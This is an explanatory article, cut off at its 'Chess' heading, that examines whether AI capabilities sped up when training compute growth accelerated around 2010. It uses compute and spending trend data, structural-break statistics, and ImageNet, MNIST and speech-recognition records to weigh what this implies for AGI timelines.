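# When AI inputs accelerate but capabilities do not: what the 2010 break in training compute says about AGI timelines

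## What are an input break and a capability break, and why compare them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People who forecast when it will arrive rely heavily on two main kinds of trend. An input trend tracks the money, researchers, data and computing power that developers put into AI. A capability trend tracks what the resulting systems can do. If more input reliably produced more capability, the two trends would tend to speed up and slow down together, but they seem not to have done so around 2010.

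Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the computing power used to train 123 milestone systems, the earliest from 1952. Until about 2010, this computing power doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. After that, it doubled roughly every six months. Better hardware explains some of the later growth, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, attributes most of it to increased spending. Measures of AI capabilities show no equally clear change in trend around 2010, though several show one in 2024.

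Forecasters can accept every number above and still disagree about what the numbers imply for AGI timelines. Some think a new era began in 2010 and that the slow decades before it are a poor guide to what comes next, so they expect AGI sooner. Others see a surge in spending that has produced fairly steady progress at a steeply rising cost, and that must end at some point.

### Inputs, capabilities and their units

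The main input here is training compute, along with the money that pays for it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Developers also use computing power on many experiments before the run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) leaves these experiments out because researchers seldom report the computing power they use. If the share of computing power that goes to experiments has changed over the years, training compute will not reflect the change.

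A capability measure is a number that describes what AI systems can do, such as an error rate, a chess rating or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Capability is much harder to track over decades than compute, because a FLOP is the same unit today as it was in 1960, but there is no fixed way to convert points on one test into points on another. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones. A longer series therefore requires combining several benchmarks, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which scores models on a single scale.

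Compute grows by multiplication, so it is easiest to handle in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. One doubling is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 OOM. With a doubling time of *D* months there are 12/*D* doublings in a year, which gives

growth in OOM per year ≈ 12 × 0.30 / *D* ≈ 3.6 / *D*.

A doubling time of six months is therefore 0.6 OOM a year, a factor of about four, and a doubling time of twenty months is 0.18 OOM a year, a factor of about 1.5. Over ten years, the slower pace multiplies compute by 64 and the faster one by about a million.

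### Jumps and bends

A structural break is a date at which the trend of a series changes in level, slope or both. In *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a review of the econometric methods, Casini and Perron (2018) call each stretch between breaks a "regime", so a series with *m* breaks has *m* + 1 regimes. In the debate about AGI, "regime" has to mean a period in which the relation between inputs, capabilities and time stays the same. Compute on its own can have two regimes in the econometric sense while the relation between compute and capability does not change.

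Changes of level and changes of slope are easy to confuse, but they have very different consequences. Suppose that in some year developers suddenly spend a hundred times as much on computing power, and that growth then continues from the new height at its old pace. This jump in level puts the field two OOM ahead, equal to about eleven years of growth at 0.18 OOM a year, and the lead never grows. Now suppose instead that nothing jumps but growth rises from 0.18 to 0.6 OOM a year. Nobody would notice at first, but after five years the series is about two OOM above its old path, and the gap keeps widening. Medical researchers estimate the two effects separately when they study what a new policy did to a hospital's figures. The standard equation in Linden (2025), *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, has one coefficient for the change in level just after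 the intervention and another for the difference between the slopes before and after.

The 2010 break in compute is a bend. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable discontinuity at the changeover, and their growth rates hardly moved when they dated it to 2012 instead. A simple model of such a series is

log *C* = *a* + *b·t* + *c*·max(0, *t* − τ),

where *C* is training compute, *t* is time in years and τ is the date of the break. Before τ the last term is zero and the line climbs at rate *b*. After τ it climbs at *b* + *c*. The two pieces meet at τ, so the model rules out a jump; to allow one, add a constant that applies only from τ onwards. With logarithms to base ten and the round figures above, *b* is about 0.18 and *c* about 0.42.

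The same model works with a capability measure in place of log *C*, with one wrinkle. Capability scales are partly a matter of choice, and a line that is straight on one scale may curve on another. A sharp kink is sturdier. Any smooth rescaling stretches the slopes just before and just after τ by the same factor, so if progress abruptly tripled in speed on one scale, it did so on the other. (The trouble is that in noisy data a kink and a gentle curve can look much alike.)

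### Testing for a break

When the date of the break is unknown, the usual method is to fit the two-piece line for each possible τ and keep the fit with the smallest sum of squared errors. That fit is always at least as close as a straight line's, because the two-piece line becomes a straight line when *c* is zero. A closer fit alone is therefore no evidence of a break.

One remedy is to penalise extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the formula *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of data points and *L* the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better. A bend adds two parameters, *c* and τ, which with 100 data points add 2 ln 100, or about 9.2, to the BIC. The bent line therefore has the lower BIC only if it raises 2 ln *L* by more than 9.2.

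The other remedy is to hide some of the data, fit both lines to the rest and see which comes closer to the hidden points. Epoch AI used both methods to test whether the growth of compute in notable models had changed again between 2010 and May 2024. Adding a bend raised the BIC from 1,351.9 to 1,358.1, and the average squared error on hidden data was 3.27 with or without it, so a straight line was good enough for that set of models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a tougher version, closer to what a forecaster has to do, to capability measures. It fits each curve only to results up to a certain date, scores its predictions over the following six months, then moves the date forward and repeats.

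None of this helps much if there are few data from before the suspected break. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a change of a given size when the change is real, and for slopes it falls quickly as the record gets shorter. With one observation a year and independent errors, the uncertainty in an estimated slope is roughly inversely proportional to the number of years raised to the power 3/2, so a record a quarter as long gives a slope about eight times as uncertain. A bend is the difference between two slopes, so if the slope before the break is uncertain, the size of the bend is too.

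Linden measured the effect by simulating 10,000 artificial series for each of many scenarios. When errors carried over moderately from one period to the next, a series of 20 periods gave an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in trend, and a series of 60 gave the same chance of detecting a 15% increase. Changes in trend were harder to detect a third or two-thirds of the way through a series than in the middle, and series of ten periods gave unreliable estimates throughout. The exact percentages depend on the noise in the simulation. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which deals with pupils' learning losses during the pandemic, rejects the idea that many time points are always necessary. A large enough change can show up in a short record, though a moderate one may not.

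Analysts guard against this problem by not looking for breaks too near the ends of a series. Casini and Perron note that the vast majority of econometric tests do this, and Epoch AI excluded any date that left fewer than ten points on one side. The compute record before 2010 just about meets that standard, with 19 systems over nearly six decades, and the growth rate changed more than threefold. Many capability series fall short of it. The data in Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI begin in December 2021, so they can't show whether there was a break in 2010. Even for recent dates, a series may have too little early data. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That result is therefore weak evidence that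 progress was steady.

### Why the dates matter

Two series that both rise for decades will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Climate researchers face this problem with temperature and radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors. In *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, Kim, Oka and colleagues (2018) model both with the same kind of bent line as the one above and test whether the bends fall on the same dates. They reason that a shared bend is much less likely to be a coincidence than a shared straight trend. Both series turned upwards in the early 1960s and slowed in the 1990s, and the test supported common dates for both changes once the researchers had filtered two natural climate cycles out of the temperatures. Their causal claim also rests on basic physics, which implies that forcing should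 warm the planet.

Compute and capabilities are in a similar position. Both have risen for as long as anyone has measured them, so their rising together is weak evidence of how much capability a given increase in compute produces. It would be more informative if capabilities had also accelerated in 2010, or if they had not and the capability data were good enough to rule out an acceleration.

The dates also matter to AGI forecasts because they can change the outside-view prior. This is a probability of AGI by a given date, based on how long ambitious technologies in broad reference classes generally take rather than on the details of current systems. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) introduces the idea with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI and did not. After *N* failures and no successes,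 the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*N* + 2). Counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, there had been 65 failures by the end of 2021, so the chance for 2022 is 1 in 67, or about 1.5%. Changing only the start year, to 2010, leaves 11 failures and raises the chance to 1 in 13, or nearly 8%.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson calls this choice the regime start-time, meaning the date before which failure to build AGI is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. If the regime started in 2010, the decades of failure before then count for little. The effect on the forecast depends on how hard AGI looked at the outset. Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance in the first year of trying, which Davidson considers far too high. With a first-year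 chance of 1 in 100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, the probability is 1.5% with either start date, because someone who expected AGI to take many centuries learns little from a few decades without it.

So a forecaster has to know whether the relation between effort and results changed in 2010, or only the amount of effort. The table lists what each combination of breaks would suggest at first.

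| | Capabilities break at about the same date | Capabilities do not break |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs break** | A new regime looks likely. Extra input seems to buy faster progress, earlier failures count for less, and AGI looks closer for as long as the inputs keep growing. | Ambiguous. Each further step may have come to need more input, some other source of progress may have slowed, or the capability record may be too poor to show a real bend. |
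| **Inputs do not break** | Something other than the measured input changed, such as the methods, or else the measure of capability did. AGI may be closer, but a forecast from compute would miss it. | One regime throughout. Old trends extend into the future, and all the years of failure count. |

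## How sharp is the break in training compute and spending?

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, an OpenAI post about well-known AI systems that used a lot of compute for their time. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. It grew 300,000-fold in the five years between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

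Developers seldom report training compute, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated it in two ways. The first method counts arithmetic operations. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times during training, and classifying one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it, so the total is a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second method uses the hardware and the training time. AlexNet's developers ran two graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) for five to six days. If the chips worked at a third of their top speed, the total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two methods don't always agree this closely, and the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of two.

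In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. Older papers often left out hardware details, so OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right for these systems. The addendum also notes that AI's several "winters", when interest and investment fell, hardly show up in the compute record. Before 2012, the compute used in a training run seems to have depended little on how much money the field was attracting.

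### From 15 systems to 123

All this was based on about 15 systems from 2012 onwards and ten from earlier, whereas Sevilla and colleagues collected 123. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable in at least one way: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable product or setting. The researchers used their own judgement for papers from 2020 onwards, which had not had time to gather citations.

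They estimated compute by OpenAI's two methods and expected most of their figures to be right within a factor of two. To see how much such errors mattered, they refitted each trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two. The table gives their doubling times with 95% intervals, and the same growth in OOM per year.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time in months | OOM per year |
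|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 (16.2 to 31.3) | 0.17 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 (15.6 to 25.0) | 0.18 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) | 0.65 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) | 0.63 |

The doubling-time intervals before and after 2010 are far apart. The fastest plausible growth in the early period was a doubling every 16.2 months, and the slowest in the later period was a doubling every 6.2 months. Even between those two bounds, the growth rate rose 2.6-fold.

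OpenAI's estimate of the doubling time, 3.4 months, is shorter than the 5.7 months found by Sevilla and colleagues mostly because OpenAI's data ended in 2017, while theirs runs to February 2022. For the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017, Sevilla and colleagues get 3.7 months from their own data. That period ends just after DeepMind's Go programs, which used an enormous amount of compute for their time. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that either a single trend slowed down after 2017, or the very largest projects had split off into a trend of their own and OpenAI had mixed the two together. They lean towards the second explanation.

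How fast training compute appears to have grown depends heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov used AlphaGo Zero to argue that growth had stalled, because OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) had needed only 1.5 times as much compute. But a later list from Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute instead of 300,000 times. On that figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months, almost exactly the trend for other systems. (The estimates may differ because most of the original figure was for games that the program played to generate its own training data, and people can disagree about whether to count those.) The 300,000-fold rise is therefore unreliable, and the six-month doubling time is a much better figure to use.

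### When the trend changed

Sevilla and colleagues dated the break to 2010 based on the history of the methods, rather than by searching for the year that fits best. Researchers had been training neural networks on GPUs since the mid-2000s. By 2010, at least one group had a network with nine hidden layers, one more than AlexNet, the 2012 network that many accounts treat as the start of the deep learning era. Speech recognition specialists embraced deep learning sometime between 2009 and early 2012. Sevilla and colleagues grant that others could reasonably pick another year.

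The choice of dividing year affects the levels of the fitted lines more than their growth rates. The line through the systems of 1952 to 2009 ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the line that starts in 2010 begins at about 10¹⁵. This fivefold gap is small given that the systems of 2010 alone range from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the dividing year is 2012, the early line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the later one begins at 10¹⁷, more than thirty times higher. Dating a change of slope too late creates an apparent jump like this, because the early line is too flat to follow the two years of fast growth. So if the break is only a change of slope, 2010 is the better date.

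Growth in training compute picked up around 2010 and then held roughly steady. In 2024, Epoch AI raised the possibility that growth had instead been speeding up gently for decades, with no sharp break. If so, a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, should fit the data after 2010 better than steady exponential growth does. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, the hyperbolic curve had a slightly worse BIC (1,354.5 against 1,351.9), and for the largest models it was far worse (276.1 against 239.3). The early data are too sparse to show whether the acceleration around 2010 took one year or five.

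### Could the break be an artefact?

The 19 systems from before 2010 are enough to estimate the average growth rate. The line fitted to them rises nearly ten orders of magnitude, and if the estimates at one end were wrong by an order of magnitude, the slope would change by only about 0.02 OOM a year. For early growth to match the pace after 2010, the systems of the 1950s would have to have used some 27 orders of magnitude less compute than Sevilla and colleagues estimate, which is far less than a single operation. But with so few systems, the data could easily miss a change within the early period, such as slow growth in the 1960s and faster growth in the 1990s.

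Selection is a more serious worry. The dataset favours systems that appeared in academic papers, in English, and that somebody considered important. Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding many more obscure papers would lengthen the early doubling time slightly and shorten the recent one, making the break look bigger. Most of the additions would be small, recent experiments, because old and little-cited papers are hard to find. This is a guess, but they also ran a check that doesn't depend on it. They kept only systems that had used more compute than any before them, which leaves less room for judgement about what is notable. The compute used by these systems doubled every 19.9 months up to 2009 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. The break still appears in this version, but its size is uncertain because there were only ten systems in the earlier group and seven in the later one,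 and the interval for the later doubling time runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months.

Training compute grew rapidly in more than one field, doubling every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language from 2009 to 2022. Only game-playing systems showed no clear trend.

The estimated growth rate since 2010 has also changed little as more data has come in. In 2022, Sevilla's group had 98 estimates for the years since 2010, which implied that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year. By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 estimates, which implied a factor of 4.1, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), a log of changes to its copy of Epoch AI's data, records a fit of 4.3 for 2010 to 2026.

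### A possible jump in 2015

Sevilla and colleagues report a second break, this time a jump in compute. Starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, some projects at large companies used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than ordinary systems of the same year. The compute used by sixteen such systems follows a separate trend, doubling every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1), while compute for ordinary systems kept growing at its earlier pace. The researchers attribute the split to "a drastic departure in funding". They cite rough outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

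The evidence for the jump is much weaker than the evidence for the bend. Sevilla and colleagues first separated the large systems from the ordinary ones by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave about the same result. Other thresholds made little difference to the growth rate, but the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction. Later data from Epoch AI give more reason for doubt. The first version of AlphaGo used 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in October 2015, but a language model called SNM-skip had used 3.0 × 10²⁰ ten months earlier, so AlphaGo no longer looks like the system that broke away from the rest.

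In 2024 Epoch AI took a simpler approach and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest to date when they came out. Their training compute grew 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Adding a bend around 2018 improved the BIC by about 21 points. After the bend, compute grew 4.2 times a year if two versions of AlphaGo are excluded, or 3.3 times if they are included. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments in 2010 were small compared with the hardware researchers could already get, so they could grow quickly once deep learning proved worth scaling up. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which took longer to put together. If this explanation is right, part of the fast growth after 2010 was a one-time catch-up with available hardware.

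### How much of the break is money?

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys:

*C* = *S* × *P*,

where *S* is spending in dollars and *P* is price-performance in FLOP per dollar. Growth rates in OOM per year are rates of change of logarithms, so they add up:

growth of *C* = growth of *S* + growth of *P*.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that spending grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, or 0.38 OOM, with a 90% interval of 0.29 to 0.47 OOM. The estimate covers 41 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest to date when it came out. Because a developer can reuse its chips after a training run, the cost of each run includes only the value the hardware lost during the run as better chips came onto the market, plus the cost of electricity.

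The estimated cost of a single model depends heavily on the accounting method. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of March 2023, cost $40 million to train by this method, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The method has much less effect on growth rates. Purchase costs and costs at cloud rental prices both grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The largest difference comes from Google's in-house chips, which have never been for sale, so outsiders have to guess their price. Without the models trained on those chips, costs grew by a factor of about three a year.

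These costs cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. For four models, they also estimated the cost of research staff at 29% to 49% of the total. If these proportions stay about the same over time, including the extra costs raises the estimate of spending but not its growth rate.

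Cottier and colleagues use a growth rate of 0.14 OOM a year, or about 38%, for price-performance. Frontier compute has grown 4.2 times a year since about 2018, or 0.62 OOM. Spending therefore accounts for 0.38 of the 0.62, or about 61%, and cheaper computation for 0.14, or 23%. The remaining 0.10 may come partly from less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second and which the price-performance figure leaves out, or from running chips closer to their top speed. Some of it may also be a mismatch, because the estimates cover somewhat different models and years.

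Spending accounts for 61% of recent growth in training compute, but for a larger share of the *break*. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is equivalent to 0.15 OOM a year. If price-performance improved at that rate before 2010, it accounts for 0.15 of the 0.17 OOM by which training compute grew each year. That leaves 0.02 OOM for spending, or growth of about 5% a year.

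| OOM per year | Before 2010 | Recent years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.17 | 0.62 | +0.45 |
| Price-performance | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Spending per training run | 0.02 | 0.38 | +0.36 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

Hardware got cheaper at about the same rate before and after the break, so it contributed nothing to the acceleration. Spending contributed 0.36 of the 0.45, or 80%. Given Cottier and colleagues' interval for cost growth, that share could be from 60% to 100%.

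The numbers in the pre-2010 column are the weakest. Moore's law describes transistors rather than operations per dollar, and the spending figure is one rough number subtracted from another. There is also a gap from 2010 to 2015, because the cost estimates start only at the end of that period. Some of the growth in those years must have come from the switch to GPUs, which OpenAI says were uncommon in machine learning before 2012. Switching gave researchers a one-time gain in compute per dollar, after which they needed more chips. OpenAI says most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100.

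A separate calculation that uses no prices supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI split the growth of frontier compute since 2018 into its physical parts. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and used chips that were 1.41 times as fast. Chip utilization also rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, though that figure comes from only 22 models. On a logarithmic scale, leaving out the small gain in utilization, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Together, more chips and longer runs increased the chip-hours in a training run 2.6 times a year, close to the 2.4 times by which Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew. The cost of a chip-hour therefore stayed about the same, and spending rose because developers used more chip-hours. Longer runs count as spending here because they tie up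 hardware that the developer could have used for something else.

### Where the series stands in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.70 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, or 0.54 OOM. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOM. Together these two rates come to 0.71 OOM, which almost exactly matches the growth in compute, though the periods differ. By these figures, higher spending now accounts for more than three-quarters of that growth.

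Chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years (about 20 months), almost the same doubling time that training compute had before 2010. If developers stopped raising their budgets and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow to roughly its pre-2010 rate.

The largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used five years earlier, or growth of 4.2 times a year. This is slightly below the dashboard's rate but within the interval of four to six times a year that Epoch AI gives for that rate.

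Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $490 million. A second calculation, from the price of the chips and electricity, gives the same total, but it is only a partial check because both use the same number of chip-hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI. On this estimate, Grok 4 cost about 12 times as much as GPT-4, released little more than two years earlier, so the cost rose nearly threefold a year. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg, who charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database in *The price of the frontier*, reports that it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026.

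The record may be out of date. At growth of five times a year, the largest training run would by now have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. Either growth has slowed or somebody has trained a larger model without publishing the figures, and we can't tell which from the public data. Estimates for recent models are often guesswork. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "speculative" because it rests on the likely size of related models. Estimates are also becoming sparse for recent models, as they are for those of the 1960s. When Our World in Data added three new systems to its copy of the data in August 2026, only one had an estimate of training compute.

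Company accounts are easier to find, and they show no sign of a slowdown in spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications. Anthropic's spending has therefore about quadrupled each year, while OpenAI's compute spending is about tripling each year. These totals include the compute used for experiments and for running models for customers, so we can't tell from them how much either company spent on its largest training run.

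## Did capabilities break around 2010 too?

The strongest candidate for a capability break is AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. The yearly contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses about each test photograph, and its main score, the top-5 error, was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the best error as 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The best program of 2011 had only got down to 25.8%, and AlexNet's rivals in 2012 were still above 25%. (People often quote 15.3% for AlexNet. That was a variant, and 16.4% is for the version that used only the contest's own training images.)

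AlexNet used an old type of neural network. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reproduces a 2013 email in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of that type, attributes AlexNet's success to very efficient GPU code, which let the team train a model in about a week on one machine and then try many variations. So in AlexNet's case, more computing power plausibly did increase capability.

### How big a jump was AlexNet?

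AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

jump in years = (improvement on the last record ÷ earlier improvement per year) − years since the last record.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this to the contest. Between 2010 and 2011 the best error fell by 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier pace, so it arrived about three years early. Measured on the logarithm of the error, it arrived four years early, and on the inverse of the error, six. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial only if it is worth at least ten years of progress, so AlexNet falls short on all three scales.

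The answers differ because each scale weights the same improvement differently. Going from 50% to 49% wrong is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%, but on the raw error scale they are equal. On a log scale, every halving of the error counts the same. The inverse of the error, which is the number of photographs a program classifies per mistake, gives even more weight to late gains. The table shows the winning entries on all three scales. The 2015 and 2017 results come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

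| Period | Winning error | Fall per year, in points | Fall per year, in per cent | Extra photographs per mistake, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 28.2% to 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.3 |
| 2011–2012 | 25.8% to 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 2.2 |
| 2012–2014 | 16.4% to 6.7% | 4.9 | 36% | 4.4 |
| 2014–2015 | 6.7% to 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 13.1 |
| 2015–2017 | 3.57% to 2.25% | 0.7 | 21% | 8.2 |

In percentage points, progress slowed after AlexNet. In proportional terms it kept AlexNet's pace for three more years, and in photographs per mistake it sped up until 2015. Constantin first wrote in *performance trends in ai* (2017) that image recognition was slowing down, then added a correction that progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear on log error, with a jump in 2012. A follow-up post, Constantin's *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), argues that log error is the more natural scale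 because an error that decays exponentially towards zero then looks like steady progress. That seems right for most of this range, and the rest of this section uses log error for all error rates.

Whatever the scale, progress in 2012 was several times faster than in the year before, but that is the only earlier year available for comparison. AlexNet has two earlier data points, the minimum that AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires. If the best program of 2011 had got 26.8% wrong instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been nearly twelve years early on the inverse scale, well over the threshold. At 24.8%, it would have been about three years early. The organisers changed the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012, which could easily have moved the error by a point, although they consider the results comparable because the number of categories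 and images stayed the same.

Besides machine learning, Grace's survey covers Boolean satisfiability solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true. These programs owed nothing to deep learning, so they serve as an unplanned control group. On one measure, the time that the fastest solvers needed for randomly generated problems fell by 6% a year between the 2007 and 2009 contests, and by 31% a year between the 2009 and 2011 contests. The rate of improvement therefore rose fivefold around 2010, but with only two intervals to compare, a change like this will happen by chance fairly often.

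A second problem with the ten-year test is that it detects jumps, while the break in training compute was a bend, or a change in the growth rate. A technology can show one without the other. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no ten-year jump in land speed records when it compared them with a single long-run line. But soon after the first jet-propelled car, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year.

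ImageNet looks more impressive as a bend in the trend. The winning error fell by an average of 33% a year from 2012 to 2017, compared with 9% from 2010 to 2011. One lucky entry could produce a jump, but it couldn't keep the error falling that fast for another five years. Results from the older PASCAL VOC contest, which began in 2005, also suggest that 2011 was not an unusually slow year. Grace notes that progress on its detection task, finding objects in a picture, was slow in 2011. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a blog post of charts, dates the end of a long flat stretch in object detection to 2012 or 2013. So image recognition probably did speed up around 2012, though the data don't show by how much.

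(Not every visual task moved as fast. By 2014 the ImageNet classification error had fallen by a factor of 4.2 since the contest began, but the error on a harder task, which also required programs to mark where the object was, had fallen by a factor of only 1.7.)

### Deep learning before AlexNet

Neural networks had started to beat other methods before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues list several cases in an appendix to support dating the deep learning era to 2010. Dan Cireşan's group substantially improved the best results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 2010 and 2011. Tomáš Mikolov's group beat all its competitors on a language task based on *Wall Street Journal* text in 2010. Cireşan's networks also won a traffic sign recognition contest against entrants using traditional methods before AlexNet appeared. Speech recognition labs were turning to deep learning in the same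 years.

These look like scattered local breaks between 2009 and 2012. It is less clear how much they add to the case for a general break, because Sevilla and colleagues also point out that drastic improvements are not rare in machine learning, so anyone who searches for big improvements near a chosen date will find some.

MNIST is the only item on the list with a longer record. By Constantin's figures, the lowest error was 0.7% to 0.8% in 1998, 0.4% around 2003, 0.39% around 2008 and 0.23% around 2013. Progress stalled between about 2003 and 2008 and then resumed, which is consistent with a break around 2010. But the test set has 10,000 digits, so the improvement after 2008 amounts to 16 more digits classified correctly.

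### Speech recognition

Speech researchers have a better benchmark. Since the 1990s they have tested programs on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. They score each program by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) collects the milestones up to 2015, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports IBM's 2017 result.

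| Period | Word error rate | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 6% |
| 2004–2012 | 15.2% to about 13% | 2% |
| 2012–2017 | about 13% to 5.5% | 16% |

The 13% is an interpolation. Saon and colleagues (2015) say that once researchers had deep networks, several groups could easily reach 12% to 14% with much simpler systems than the 2004 winner. They give no year, so 2012 is a guess, but moving it by a year or two does not remove the bend. They credit a 2011 paper with first demonstrating large gains from deep networks on this task, and Constantin also dates the jump in speech recognition to 2011. The yearly rates are approximate because the evaluations before 2015 did not all use the same recordings.

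Speech recognition therefore shows the clearest capability break close to 2010. Progress had nearly stopped, and it became about eight times as fast. Experts had taken the slowdown seriously: Grace cites a 2012 talk in which the speech researcher Roger Moore said that error rates on conversational speech appeared to be levelling off at 20% to 50%. In 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported a machine error of 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. (Other estimates of human error on this task are 5.1% and about 4%, so whether the machine had really caught up depends on which humans one asks.)

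The first row of the table complicates this, because the error fell almost as fast in the late 1990s as in the mid-2010s, without deep networks and while training compute was still doubling about every 20 months. Deep learning appears to start a new trend if the series begins in 2000, but if it begins in 1995, progress appears to stall for a decade and then return to its old pace. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) also attributes the recent gains to better models and more training data, not only to more computing power.

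### Chess

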